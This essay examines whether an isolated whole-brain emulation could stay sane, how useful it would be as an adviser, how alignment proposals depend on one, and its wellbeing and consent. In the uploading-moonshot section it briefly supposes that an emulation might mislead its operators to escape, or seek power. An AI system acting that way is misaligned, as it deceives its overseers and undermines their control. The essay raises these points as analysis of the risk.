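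A fast emulation would need a small robot body to keep up with its thoughts. Hanson calculates that an emulation running about 260 times faster than a person could have a body seven millimetres tall. It might live among tiny trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day. It could also live in virtual reality or control a body somewhere else.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson expects most emulations, or "ems", to live and work in virtual reality. Their offices would be plain enough not to distract them, but they would spend their free time in very comfortable, beautiful places where violence was impossible. Companies could copy good workers cheaply, so wages would fall to little more than the cost of running an em, and ems would work most of the time. They would be poor, but they wouldn't have to suffer hunger, illness, pain or dirt.

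Even in this world, two ems running a thousand times faster than people could chat normally only if their computers were within about 15 kilometres of each other, because signals would take too long to travel further. Software characters clever enough to be good company would usually cost too much, so ems would have to rely on each other. *Book Review*, an essay on Hanson's book, describes one way to give a worker rest. One em spends every day on holiday, and each morning its employer copies it and puts the copies to work, so they start work remembering only holidays.

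Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so humans who do best in the em economy, and thinks they would tend to be calm and conscientious. We can therefore learn little from his predictions about how an ordinary donor would cope. He also assumes that a virtual world can meet a human brain's needs, which Eli Dourado, another economist and a former student of his, denies.

### Dourado's objection

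In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Dourado argues that human brains evolved for life in the Palaeolithic, the long period when all people were foragers. He cites high rates of depression in rich countries as evidence that they already cope badly with modern life. Becoming an emulation would be a much bigger change than moving from the savannah to an office. Programmers could simulate a forager's diet, sunlight and exercise, but they might miss thousands of factors for every one they thought of. He concludes that emulations would almost certainly go insane, however hard people tried to help them.

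In an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says that ems would inherit the desires that evolution gave humans, even those that no longer served a purpose. An em might, for example, want food it did not need. But such a desire would cause suffering only if the em could not satisfy it, and a simulated meal might be enough.

Dourado's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. He says that 15% of people in developed countries are severely depressed, but that is close to the proportion who have a major depressive episode at some point in their lives. Far fewer are depressed at any one time. And if most office workers stay sane in conditions very unlike those of foragers, an unnatural environment does not by itself drive people mad. Dourado could reply that emulation is a much more extreme change.

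How extreme an emulation's situation is depends on what reaches its brain. An emulation could have a simulated body, rather than the "disembodied existence" that Dourado describes. Its surroundings can affect it only through the signals and substances that its operators model, so the operators do not have to identify every feature of forager life. If the simulated eyes, nerves and blood deliver what they would on a healthy day outdoors, the brain benefits even from features that nobody has listed. The number of substances in the body is large but manageable. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 2,000 to 2,500, and only those that reach the brain would matter.

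Giving an emulation a simulated body and surroundings reduces the problem but does not solve it. Replaying a recording of one good day would not work. The operators might also leave out a substance because they did not know it affected the brain.

Doctors made this kind of mistake when they learned to feed people entirely through a vein in the late 1960s. The early mixtures kept patients alive, but over the years some became ill because the mixtures had too little zinc, copper, selenium or other nutrients. One patient's chromium deficiency became apparent only after more than three years. Dourado would be right to expect similar surprises with emulations. But only a handful of important nutrients turned out to be missing. Doctors found and added them one by one, and many people have since lived on such mixtures for decades.

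### Finding the missing factors by trial

Researchers could look for many of the factors before anyone ran an emulation. Sandberg told Gizmodo that people could test how gut bacteria affect them by changing their own. Such tests would also show which factors to ignore. Gizmodo cites a 1988 study in which people were happier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forced them to smile. But when 17 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016, they found no clear effect on how funny people thought cartoons were.

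| Possible factor | Who could help to test it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between a movement and its visible effect | Volunteers in virtual reality | Minutes |
| Daily rhythm of hormones | Patients who take replacement hormones | Days or weeks |
| Gut bacteria | Volunteers who change their diet or take antibiotics | Weeks or months |
| Smell | People who have lost it | Months or years |
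| Something nobody has thought of | Only an emulation | Unknown |

Emulated animals could reveal some other gaps, though a mouse could not report that food no longer tasted good. The operators would then have to experiment on a human emulation, running one saved copy repeatedly.

Suppose the emulation becomes depressed after three months, and the operators suspect that one of 1,000 missing factors is responsible. They could restart the saved copy with half of the factors supplied, and whether it stayed well would show which half contained the cause. They could then repeat the test on that half, and so on. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten runs would be enough to find the cause.

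At a hundred times natural speed, the ten three-month runs would take the operators about nine days. The emulation would live through two and a half years in total, and about half of the runs would probably end in depression. Each run would start from the saved state, so no copy would remember more than its own three months, but it would still have lived through them. Dourado doubts that anyone would be allowed to continue such trials after the first failures.

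The search would also be harder in practice. Two factors might cause trouble only when both are missing, or the scan might have left a fault that no change of surroundings could correct. Hanson expects most early uploads to have such faults, for example in how hormones regulate emotion, and to go mad too. Above all, the operators can supply only factors they know about. If the emulation declined even in the best surroundings they could build, they would know that something was wrong but not what it was.

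So Dourado's warning about unknown factors is justified, though his certainty about insanity is not. The warning applies most strongly to emulations that run for a long time, since a deficiency that takes three years to appear would not affect one that runs for a week.

### Changing the emulation instead

The operators could also change the emulation so that it had less need of a body or surroundings. The blog post *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* argues that a human mind needs a body, though a virtual one would do. It adds that somebody could alter an uploaded mind to suit life without a body, but that this would make it less human.

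Isolation changes only the input $I$, but an edit that makes isolation bearable changes $f$, the rules the brain follows. Each such edit therefore makes the program less of an emulation of that person.

Small edits to an upload might matter little. The blogger jokes that an upload could always have caffeine in its system. People who drink coffee or take antidepressants usually remain recognisably themselves, so an edit that imitated such a drug could be equally mild, and the operators could undo it by restoring a saved copy.

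A deeper edit might remove boredom or the desire for company. This would be much riskier, because the brain circuits involved probably have several functions. Boredom helps people give up on a bad approach, and a father who could no longer miss his children might also care less about what happened to them. In the 1940s and 1950s, surgeons cut connections to patients' frontal lobes to relieve severe distress. Many patients became calmer, but many also lost initiative and some of their personality. Editors could work far more precisely in software, but they would still have to know what each connection did. Hanson expects only a limited set of changes to emulations to be useful, because the brain is too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise it.

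Choosing a suitable donor would avoid this problem. Someone who already enjoyed long periods alone, as Beatriz Flamini did in her cave, might tolerate isolation without any change to $f$. A company that needed an engineer could choose among many donors, but a family who wanted a copy of a particular person could not.

If the operators did edit an emulation, they could measure how much it had changed by asking edited and unedited copies the same questions and comparing the answers. Two unedited copies would also give somewhat different answers, so the edit would have changed the person noticeably if the edited copy's answers differed from theirs by more than that. The questions would have to cover what the person loved and feared as well as what they knew, since an edit to suit the person to solitude could leave every professional answer the same.

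## How useful an isolated emulation would be as an adviser

An emulation that stayed sane, in a comfortable simulated room with plenty to do, could still be a poor adviser. It might lack a fact it needed, or spend years on a mistake that a colleague would have noticed quickly. But it could do things that no living adviser can, such as thinking about a question for a year while its client waits a day, or meeting every client in the same rested state.

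### A year in a sealed room

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what a year of uninterrupted thought would be worth. The chamber, where a year passes for each day outside, comes from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once per outside day, so the occupants can't leave or communicate with anyone outside until their year is up, and they have only what they brought.

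Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for an isolated emulation. An emulated medical researcher could not run a trial because she would have no access to patients. She could read about other people's experiments but would struggle to combine their results, since papers often leave out figures that a reader has to request from the authors. If her laptop broke and she had no spare, she might be unable to work for the rest of the year.

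She would also have nobody to criticise her work. People find flaws in other people's ideas more easily than in their own, and Gwern mentions the theory that reasoning evolved mainly for winning arguments. A researcher working alone can easily spend a month on work that a small mistake invalidates, or on reinventing something standard in another field. Colleagues in the chamber would help, but might lack the right expertise.

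Isolated emulations would be most useful to people who need to finish work before their competitors. A hedge fund could give emulations of its analysts a large store of data and get a year's research overnight. A software company could have emulations of its programmers clear a backlog of bugs, though they could not release a prototype halfway through to see how users reacted.

An emulation running 365 times as fast as a person on a disconnected computer would be in a similar position. Gwern argues that a connected emulation escapes most of the chamber's drawbacks, for four reasons. Two of them also apply to an emulation with no connection:

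| Drawback for people in the chamber | Connected emulation | Sealed emulation |
|---|---|---|
| No contact for up to a year | Slow contact, with other work to do while it waits | No contact |
| A year's food, power and medical care to arrange | The outside world supplies the power and repairs | The same |
| Only the people and materials that went in | Can fetch data and enlarge or change its team | Only what the operators loaded |
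| A year older on leaving | No bodily ageing | No bodily ageing |

Contact would still be slow. A web page that loads in one second would take six subjective minutes. Gwern thinks this would be painful but much better than waiting for a door to open. The emulation could work on another task while it waited.

Gwern suspects that people who mock the idea of a powerful "brain in a box" are imagining a mind in the chamber. Their scepticism is mostly justified for an emulation that really is sealed in. It would not have to pay for food or lose a year of life, but it could not run experiments or hear criticism.

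A fast emulation's knowledge would go out of date slowly relative to the time it experienced. A tax lawyer's emulation that was up to date when its operators sealed it in would probably still know the current tax rate after a subjective year in isolation, because only a day would have passed outside. It would be more likely to need information that already existed when it was sealed in but that nobody had thought to load. But a saved copy that sat unused for five years would have missed five years of legislation, however briefly it then ran.

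### How much speed helps

How much a fast emulation speeds up a project depends on how much of the work it can do alone. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. If the emulation can do a share $p$ of the work in isolation and runs $s$ times as fast as a person, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

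Here $p/s$ is the time the isolated work now takes, as a fraction of the project's original length, and $1-p$ is the time taken by everything else. However fast the emulation runs, $S$ can't exceed $1/(1-p)$. If half the work has to happen outside, the project can at best go twice as fast.

Gwern's rule of thumb is that more concrete fields benefit less. The shares in this table are guesses made to illustrate the rule:

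| Field | Share done in isolation ($p$) | Speed-up when $s = 365$ | Time for a 100-day project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.99 | 79 | 1.3 days |
| Philosophy | 0.9 | 9.8 | 10 days |
| Policy advice | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50 days |
| Laboratory science | 0.1 | 1.1 | 90 days |

An isolated emulation would be most useful as an adviser on mathematics, because a mathematician needs little beyond a good library and software can check a proof written out in full formal detail. The software could run on the same isolated computer and do part of what a critical colleague does. It could not check whether a theorem was interesting, or whether the formal statement meant what the client intended.

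Philosophers also work mainly with arguments and imagined cases, but they rely on other people to object, because no program can check whether a philosophical argument is sound. A share of 0.9 would require the emulation to think of most of the objections itself, which may be too much to expect because people are bad at finding flaws in their own ideas.

A policy adviser needs current facts, many of which are not written down anywhere. Somebody has to ask the hospital how many beds are really in use and find out whether the unions would accept a new rota. The emulation could work out in minutes what would follow from each possible answer, but it would then have to wait for the real answer. An isolated emulation would help least with laboratory science. It could design an experiment and analyse the results, but experiments on cells and patients would take as long as ever.

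A policy adviser that kept running during the 50 days of outside work in the table would wait 50 subjective years. Its operators should therefore pause it whenever it has nothing to do.

Isolation might also make the emulation less efficient. If everything took it twice as long as it would take a person with colleagues, $s$ would halve, but the speed-up would fall only from 79 to 65 in mathematics and from 9.8 to 9.5 in philosophy. The speed-up in philosophy would fall much further, to 4.9, if the client discovered at the end that the work was wrong and had to start again, including the outside part. The operators of a fast adviser should therefore worry much more about whether its answers are right than about how quickly it finds them.

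### Short sessions from a saved copy

Operators could consult the emulation without leaving it alone for long. They would save one copy when it was rested and well informed. For each question, they would start that copy, let it work for up to 48 subjective hours, take its answer and stop it. At 365 times natural speed, this takes

$$\frac{48 \times 60}{365} \approx 8 \text{ minutes}.$$

One computer could get through about 60 such sessions in an eight-hour working day. The emulation would experience each one as the first.

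Restarting the emulation would prevent months of loneliness and boredom from building up, but would not by itself make 48 hours without any input safe, because the McGill volunteers began hallucinating after about 31 hours on average. The operators would still need to give the emulation something to see or hear, or keep the sessions shorter.

Restarting the emulation for each client would also protect clients from each other. A long-serving adviser comes to trust some clients and resent others, and a persuasive client might permanently change its opinions. A restarted copy would not remember earlier conversations, so previous clients would not influence its advice, and it could keep each client's secrets from the others.

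Operators could also use restarts to test the advice. They might present the case for a new dam first in one session and the case against it first in another. If the emulation always sided with the case it read first, they would know not to rely on its opinion. A living adviser would remember the first trial, which would spoil the second.

The emulation would never learn from its work. If it recommended a type of valve that failed two years later, it would keep recommending that valve unless somebody told it about the failure. It also could not acquire the judgment that people gain from seeing how their advice turns out over many years. It could leave notes for later sessions, but notes can't fully convey that kind of judgment, just as a doctor can't fully write down how to tell at a glance that a child is seriously ill.

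Briefing would take up much of each session too. If the papers on a case take 40 hours to read, a 48-hour session leaves eight hours for thinking and sleep. The operators could instead save the copy again after it had read the papers, and start every session on that case from the new save. Each new save would preserve more experience, but also any tiredness, bias or mistaken belief the copy had acquired. If they saved at the end of every session and started the next one from that save, they would have a long-running emulation with pauses.

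In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations ("ems") to organise much of their work in a similar way. An em facing a task of a few hours would create a short-lived copy, which he calls a "spur", to do it. The spur would then end or retire to a much slower speed. This makes economic sense when the memory of the task is worth less than the cost of keeping another copy running. Whether it would be good for the spur is a question about the wellbeing of restarted copies. For the client, spurs seem best suited to self-contained questions that a capable person could answer in a day or two.

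### Long deliberation

The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. An emulation running 365 times as fast as a person could do seven years of work in a week. But a reviewer found a serious gap in Wiles's proof, and he needed about another year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to repair it. Wiles also had his family and his university around him during those seven years, so he was much less isolated than an emulation could be.

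His case suggests that long solitary work can succeed but needs checking. Suppose an isolated thinker has a 2% chance each month of making a basic error that it will never notice. The chance of at least one such error is about 22% after a year and 91% after ten years. If an outside reviewer caught nine out of ten of these errors, the chance that at least one remained uncaught after ten years would be about 21%.

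However, reviewing the emulation's work would slow it down considerably. At 365 times natural speed, it would produce a month's work every two hours, and no human reviewer could keep up. If it paused after every subjective month while somebody spent a day reading its work, ten years of work would take 130 days instead of ten, which is still 28 times as fast as a person. Reviewing less often would be quicker, but the emulation could build more work on an error before anyone found it.

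Mental ageing might also limit how long an emulation could stay useful. Gwern counts freedom from ageing as a major advantage, since an emulated student could earn a dozen PhDs without growing old. Hanson agrees that an emulation's hardware need not decay, but he doubts that its mind would stay flexible. As people get older, they know more but find it harder to learn new ways of thinking. He compares this to large computer programs, which become harder to change as programmers adapt them to new purposes. If he is right, experience itself makes a mind less flexible, and even a perfectly maintained emulation would become too inflexible to be useful after enough subjective time.

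Nobody has observed a human mind with more than about 120 years of experience, so the limit on how much a mind can handle is unknown. An emulation running 365 times as fast as a human brain would accumulate that much experience in four months. Its operators could then go back to a younger saved copy, but they would lose anything the older one had learned but could not explain.

### Proposals that depend on such an adviser

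Some AI safety researchers hope to use a copied or modelled person to do thinking that nobody has time for. They would ask it harder questions than a client usually asks an adviser, including what an extremely powerful machine should try to achieve.

One approach is what Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The designers describe a process for finding out what is good, rather than writing down the answer themselves, and build an AI to pursue whatever the process would recommend. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the value $U(w)$ of a possible world $w$ is how good a person would judge $w$ to be after an idealised process of reflection. It is hard to say what "idealised" means, and part of the answer is where the person reflects and with whom.

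### Christiano's centuries of reflection

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out what he believed was the first precise goal for an AI that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, describes the proposal as follows:

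1. The designers make a mathematical model of one human brain.
2. They specify an environment in which the brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good. In this imagined setting, the person has powerful computers to help.
3. They define $U$ as whatever measure of value the person eventually chooses.

The AI would be bound by the result of this process but would not have to run it, because it would act on its best estimate of what the person would conclude. The post compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define precisely but extremely hard to calculate. A critic might doubt that even a capable AI could estimate the result of centuries of thought.

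The proposal therefore assumes that a person could reflect for centuries in an artificial environment and remain sane and recognisably the same person. No evidence from living people covers a period that long, and Hanson's argument about inflexible minds gives a reason to doubt it. The computers would help if the person could use them to create company and better surroundings, but they would have to stay well long enough to do so.

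The blog post's main objection is that every choice about the brain model and its environment is a hidden moral choice. Hungry people, for example, are less generous and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But knowing what hunger is like may also be part of why people care about the hungry. Perhaps the model should feel hunger but make no decisions until it has eaten. The designers also have to decide how long the process runs and whether the person can go for a walk, although they have no reliable intuitions about how such details would affect the result.

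The person might reach the same conclusions in any reasonable environment, which would answer the objection. The post describes this as possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. The risk is greater than with an ordinary adviser because the AI would pursue $U$ as hard as it could. A measure of value that is nearly right can still have terrible results when something powerful maximises it, since the world that scores highest may be one where the measure is badly wrong.

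### Leake's question-answer interval

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses short sessions instead. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, give the mathematics. In outline, it works like this:

1. A computer fills a file with a gigabyte of random data, called the question. Because the data is random, it picks out one particular moment in the world's history.
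2. A person at that computer spends a fixed period writing a file in reply, called the answer.
3. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question file had contained a real question, such as what the AI should value.
4. The imagined answer can ask for another imagined session with a new question, which can include notes from the session before.

The imagined person in each session has her own body and room and is living through an ordinary day, so QACI avoids almost all the problems of isolation. It assumes only that she can stay sane and concentrate for one session, which is much easier to believe than that she could reflect stably for centuries.

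Her notes are a weaker part of the arrangement. A gigabyte of plain text holds roughly 170 million words, but a person reading 250 words a minute for ten hours gets through only 150,000, less than a thousandth of the file. She could search the rest, but each session can build only on ideas that she can find and understand in the time she has. If solving the problem requires somebody to develop a new way of thinking over ten years, a series of one-day sessions might never solve it.

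Accidents are another difficulty. In one imagined session, she might spill coffee on the keyboard and send nonsense to the next. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per session has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million sessions. One suggested remedy is to put slightly different versions of the question to a thousand copies of her in parallel and combine their answers. This would filter out isolated accidents, but it might not stop a bad idea that most of the copies found persuasive and passed on in their notes. The chain could then reach a conclusion she would never have agreed to, even though each session began with the same sane person.

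### The uploading moonshot

The LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether an upload needs a body while discussing the uploading moonshot. This crash programme would create real emulations, in the hope that human minds running in software could help make advanced AI safe.

It therefore makes the strongest practical assumptions. The emulated researchers would have to stay well for months or years of subjective time, in surroundings that engineers had built in a hurry. They would also need a connection to the outside, because AI safety research involves experiments. Many of these run on computers, so an emulation would have to wait less often than it would in biology. But training a large AI system still takes weeks of outside time, which could be decades for a fast emulation.

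The essay *3. Uploading* objects that this plan to use uploads to make AI trustworthy is backwards, because people would need a trustworthy AI to control the uploads. A faithful copy of a person has human desires, including for its own safety, status and power, which are different from a desire for what is best for other people. Even a good person may become a tyrant if given enough power.

An emulation with only a text channel couldn't easily seize power, but its isolation would give it a strong motive to mislead its operators if it wanted to get out. How much this matters depends on whether people can check its answers. If a proof passes a reliable checking program, it doesn't matter why the emulation wrote it. Advice about which AI system to trust is harder to check, so the emulation's motives could matter more than its intelligence.

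### Uploading by imitation

A fourth proposal would produce something like an upload without a detailed brain scan. Engineers would train a neural network to predict what a particular person does next, using recordings of the person's brain activity to make the task easier. They would then supply older and older recordings, so that the network had to do more of the person's thinking itself. Eventually it might think and act as the person would, and its interests might be close enough to the person's that the person could trust it.

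Supporters assume that the emulation would have a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware. They accept that someone could turn an emulation against the person it was copied from by running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane, but they expect competent operators to avoid this. They also expect the emulation's values to drift. To keep representing the person, it would have to keep studying them, which it could not do in isolation.

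The training method creates another risk. If the recordings left out something the person was responding to, such as a colleague's expression, the network would have to learn to predict the colleague as well. The network would then be partly a model of the person's surroundings, and it might behave unlike the person when those surroundings disappeared.

A comment in *Superintelligence 22*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, warns that a model could match a person's past behaviour while working quite differently inside. Such a model would be much less predictable than a copy of the brain once its environment changed. Isolation is a change of this kind, so engineers should be especially reluctant to isolate an emulation made by imitating a person's behaviour.

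The four proposals make very different assumptions about the person's circumstances:

| Proposal | Surroundings | How long one person must stay sane | What could change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An artificial environment with powerful computers | Centuries | The design of the environment |
| QACI | The person's own room on an ordinary day | One session | Ideas passed on in the notes |
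| Uploading moonshot | Whatever the engineers can build in time | Months or years | Poor surroundings, self-interest |
| Uploading by imitation | A comfortable virtual world | As long as it represents the person | Drift away from the original |

### When the values change but the logic does not

An emulation that still reasoned perfectly could give different advice if its values changed. Suppose a city could build a flood barrier that would save 60 people, none of them born yet, but only by closing a clinic that would save 40 people alive today. An adviser that counts all lives equally would recommend the barrier. One that gives people alive today twice as much weight would recommend keeping the clinic open, because the 40 would count as 80. If a long time alone moved an emulation from one view to the other, its recommendation would reverse, even though a test of its reasoning would find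 no errors.

A person's surroundings probably affect their moral views. In the comments on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a questioner argues that people's basic principles determine only a small part of their moral opinions, and that much of the rest comes from their environment, especially from how they compete for status. Some people belong to groups that reward them for refusing to reconsider. If this is right, copying a person's brain isn't enough to determine what that person would think after years in another setting.

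The talk is about an AI design by June Ku that would also work out a person's values by simulating how their brain might continue. Ku accepts that any such simulation has to take place in particular circumstances, which bring their own influences, and includes a step meant to correct for them. But correcting for an influence requires first recognising that it is a distortion rather than a good reason to change one's mind.

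Isolation could improve or worsen an adviser's moral views. Somebody who grew up among slave owners might find it easier to see that slavery is wrong after a few years away from neighbours who depended on it. But they might also stop caring about those neighbours, or become attached to a theory with no one there to point out its cruel results. Friends and opponents put pressure on people to conform, but they also remind them how their decisions would affect others. An isolated emulation would lose both influences, and nobody knows which loss would matter more.

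An emulation's own opinion of how its values had changed would be of little help. Most people approve of how their values have changed over the years, but they judge the change by the values they have now. An emulation that had stopped caring about the living might sincerely describe this as moral progress.

The operators could at least detect the change the way they would detect the effects of an edit, by comparing the emulation's answers with those of a fresh copy started from its original save. They could then ask the long-running emulation to explain the difference, and see whether its reasons convinced the fresh copy and several people outside. A change that came from a good argument should often pass this test, and one that came from loneliness or bitterness should usually fail. But the test would tend to reject sound conclusions that take years to understand, and the fresh copy might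 trust its older self too readily.

A client could also run the emulation in several settings, some with more company than others, and rely only on advice that was the same in all of them. This should work well for most practical questions, since people with different values can agree on how to repair a water main. On the largest moral questions, the advice would probably differ between settings. The client would need moral views of its own to decide which setting had produced the best judgment.

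## The wellbeing of an isolated emulation

An emulation that gives good advice for years might be content, miserable, or incapable of either. It has wellbeing in the ordinary sense only if it is conscious or has interests for some other reason.

### What it takes to have interests

*The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) compares kicking over a small pyramid of pebbles with kicking a dog. Pebbles have no feelings or desires, so kicking them over can wrong only the person who stacked them. Kicking the dog harms the dog, even if its owner gave permission.

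People who think that experience depends on causal organisation expect a good emulation to have experiences, while those who think it depends on biology expect it to have none. Integrated information theory, a prominent scientific theory of consciousness, also gives reason for doubt because it ties consciousness to the physical causes inside the hardware, not to the program. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* describes a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that, on this theory, an ordinary computer could copy a system's functions perfectly and still not share its experience. An emulation might then feel nothing on a conventional computer but feel something on hardware built more like a brain.

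An emulation that felt nothing might still have interests, since it would have goals that people could frustrate. Bostrom thinks it is not obvious that beings without feelings lack moral claims. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza note that some ethical theories give most weight to pleasure and pain, others give most weight to rational capacities, and others give some weight to social relationships. If moral status came only from relationships, cutting an emulation off from everybody would, oddly, weaken its claim to better treatment.

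*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for treating emulations whose mental properties are uncertain. As BioEdge quotes it, people should assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly. On this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Bostrom defends similar caution with a story about two pest exterminators who have sealed a building. One thinks he heard a knock from inside. The other says that it may have been the wind and that, since they can't be sure, they should start fumigating.

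The case for caution is strongest when precautions take little effort, as when the exterminators would only have to wait a minute. It is less clear how much people should give up for a program that may feel nothing. The rule also covers only what an emulation might be able to feel. To estimate what it does feel, its operators would have to consider how the original person would feel in the same conditions, so the evidence from prisoners and patients matters.

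In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that people would start to get relevant evidence once they could ask a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain. Its answer about consciousness may be weak evidence. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, quotes a respondent who pointed out that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about uploading would keep expressing enthusiasm simply because it was faithful. It would also say that it was conscious, for the same reason. But if we assume that it is conscious, its answer about pain is as informative as the original person's would be.

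### Three theories of wellbeing in one room

Suppose the retired engineer's emulation lives in a plain simulated room with a bed, a desk and a window overlooking a lawn. The water company sends her questions by text and she answers them. She knows she is an emulation, and nobody visits her. How well her life is going depends partly on what wellbeing is, and philosophers have three main theories.

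Hedonists say a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, the plain room is bad only if it makes her feel bad, and she has a good life if she enjoys the work and sleeps soundly.

Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well if they get what they want. The engineer may want to keep the city's water clean, and her answers help with that. She may also want to see her grandchildren, and that desire goes unmet even on days when she is too busy to think about them.

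Objective list theorists say that some things are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Their lists usually include friendship, knowledge, achievement and some control over one's own life. The isolated emulation has achievement and some knowledge, but no friends and hardly any control over her life.

The theories disagree more clearly when her situation changes:

| Change | Pleasure and pain | Satisfied desires | List of goods |
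|---|---|---|---|
| She gets used to the room and wants nothing else | Better | Better | Still poor, because she has no friends |
| The company secretly ignores her answers | No difference | Worse | Worse |
| Mindless software characters pose as her old friends | Better | No better, if she wants her real friends | No better |
| Editors remove her wish for company | Better | Better, on a simple version of the theory | No better |
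| She is miserable but solves a hard problem | Bad | Mixed | Mixed |

Most locked-in patients in the French survey rated their wellbeing at or above the midpoint of the scale, which is evidence that people adapt to severe losses. An objective list theorist could reply that most of those patients had partners, unlike an isolated emulation, and that a person can get used to a bad life without it becoming a good one.

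Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, meets the same disagreement when he tries to describe an emulated life that is clearly worth creating. He accepts that a human life in isolation might be miserable, so he adds surroundings in which the emulation seems to meet many interesting people. That might satisfy a hedonist, but he grants that others may see no value in a life that depends on this deception. He finally replaces the lone emulation with a community whose members really meet.

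On all three theories, distress makes her life worse, at least if she wants to be free of it, and a visit from somebody she loves would make it better. The theories conflict mostly when the operators deceive or edit her. Deception and editing may also be the cheapest ways to keep an isolated emulation calm, so operators would have a motive to favour hedonism.

### Harms that living people rarely face

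Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that emulations would be extremely vulnerable. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An isolated emulation is in this position for almost everything it needs, including the electricity that keeps it running. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the computer could erase or alter an emulation, or copy it without its knowledge.

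An isolated emulation depends on others about as much as a small child does, but children grow up, while an emulation with an adult's mind might stay dependent for as long as it exists. Airline passengers also trust other people with their lives, but they choose to, and only for a few hours.

An emulation's distress can also be very hard to detect. A guard can hear a prisoner shouting or notice that he has stopped eating, but people who correspond with an emulation only by text have just its words to go on. It would choose those words carefully if it believed that the company deleted copies that complained, and an emulation with no output could not complain at all.

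A fast emulation can live through months in a weekend, so its operators could cause a great deal of suffering just by forgetting to pause it. The emulation could not leave. Death limits how long a person can suffer, but an emulation has no such limit unless somebody gives it one.

Repeatedly restarting an emulation from the same saved copy prevents loneliness from building up, but it also prevents the emulation from adapting. Suppose waking as an emulation is frightening for the first hour, after which people get used to it. If the operators run the same saved copy for an hour 60 times a day, they create 60 hours of fear a day, and no run lasts long enough for the fear to pass. They could largely avoid this by letting one copy settle in, saving it again, and starting later runs from that version.

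It is not obvious how to add up such hours. Kent asks whether living the same life $N$ times, with identical experiences, is worth $N$ times as much as living it once, or only about as much. His emulations have to be isolated, because messages from outside would make the runs differ. A sealed emulation that received the same question under the same conditions could repeat a session exactly. If identical lives counted only once, running a miserable session a thousand times would be no worse than running it once. That is hard to believe, because somebody suffers in each run, and the other runs do nothing to relieve that suffering. In practice, the sessions would usually differ because the emulation would receive different questions.

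### Whether ending a copy harms it

Suppose the operators delete a copy after it has worked for 48 hours. Sandberg points out that death is usually bad because it can involve suffering and because it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. But if the operators can restore an emulation from a backup, it may lose only its memories since the last save. He calls this a partial death and thinks it seems less bad.

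Something similar happens to patients who take certain sedatives. They can talk to the doctor during a procedure and remember nothing afterwards, and hardly anybody thinks that a person has died. The comparison is imperfect because the patient's brain carries on with any effects the forgotten hour had on it, while an emulation's next session starts from a state that the deleted copy never influenced.

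How much a copy loses when its session ends probably depends on how long it has been running. After 48 hours, it has little that the saved version lacks. After ten subjective years, it might have its own theories, habits and attachments, which restarting the saved version would not bring back. On the desire theory, the loss also depends on whether the copy wants to go on. One copy might see the end of a session as like losing a weekend, and another might be terrified of it.

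*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, also suggests that emulations might differ in moral status from living people, partly because others can copy and restore them. But a backup makes deletion less harmful only if the restored emulation continues the deleted one's life in a sense that matters. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) warns that even if a person's experience may continue elsewhere, concluding that it is harmless to end one run would need further premises about identity and welfare.

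The operators could avoid the problem by storing each copy's final state instead of deleting it. The copy would then be paused indefinitely and somebody could wake it later, though a promise to do so means little if nobody intends to keep it.

MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to switch off a living person in some condition, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Developers who made faulty emulations might then have to look after a large number of emulated "patients". Sandberg is unsure whether they could store a damaged emulation while they worked on a better version. Storing a suffering emulation would at least stop its suffering, which doctors cannot do for some living patients.

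### Whether the donor's consent binds the copy

A donor might sign a contract before the scan, agreeing that the emulation will work for the water company. The emulation would remember signing it, and people often bind their future selves, so one could argue that the emulation has already agreed.

Chomanski objects that an emulation's makers impose its vulnerability without its consent, because it cannot accept or refuse anything before it exists. This objection is weaker if the emulation is the donor, who did exist when signing the contract, than if it is someone else who must live under conditions the donor accepted. According to the biostasis survey, running on a computer controlled by someone with other interests is more worrying for people who think the emulation would be them. Donors who think it would be a stranger might therefore sign harsher contracts than other donors would.

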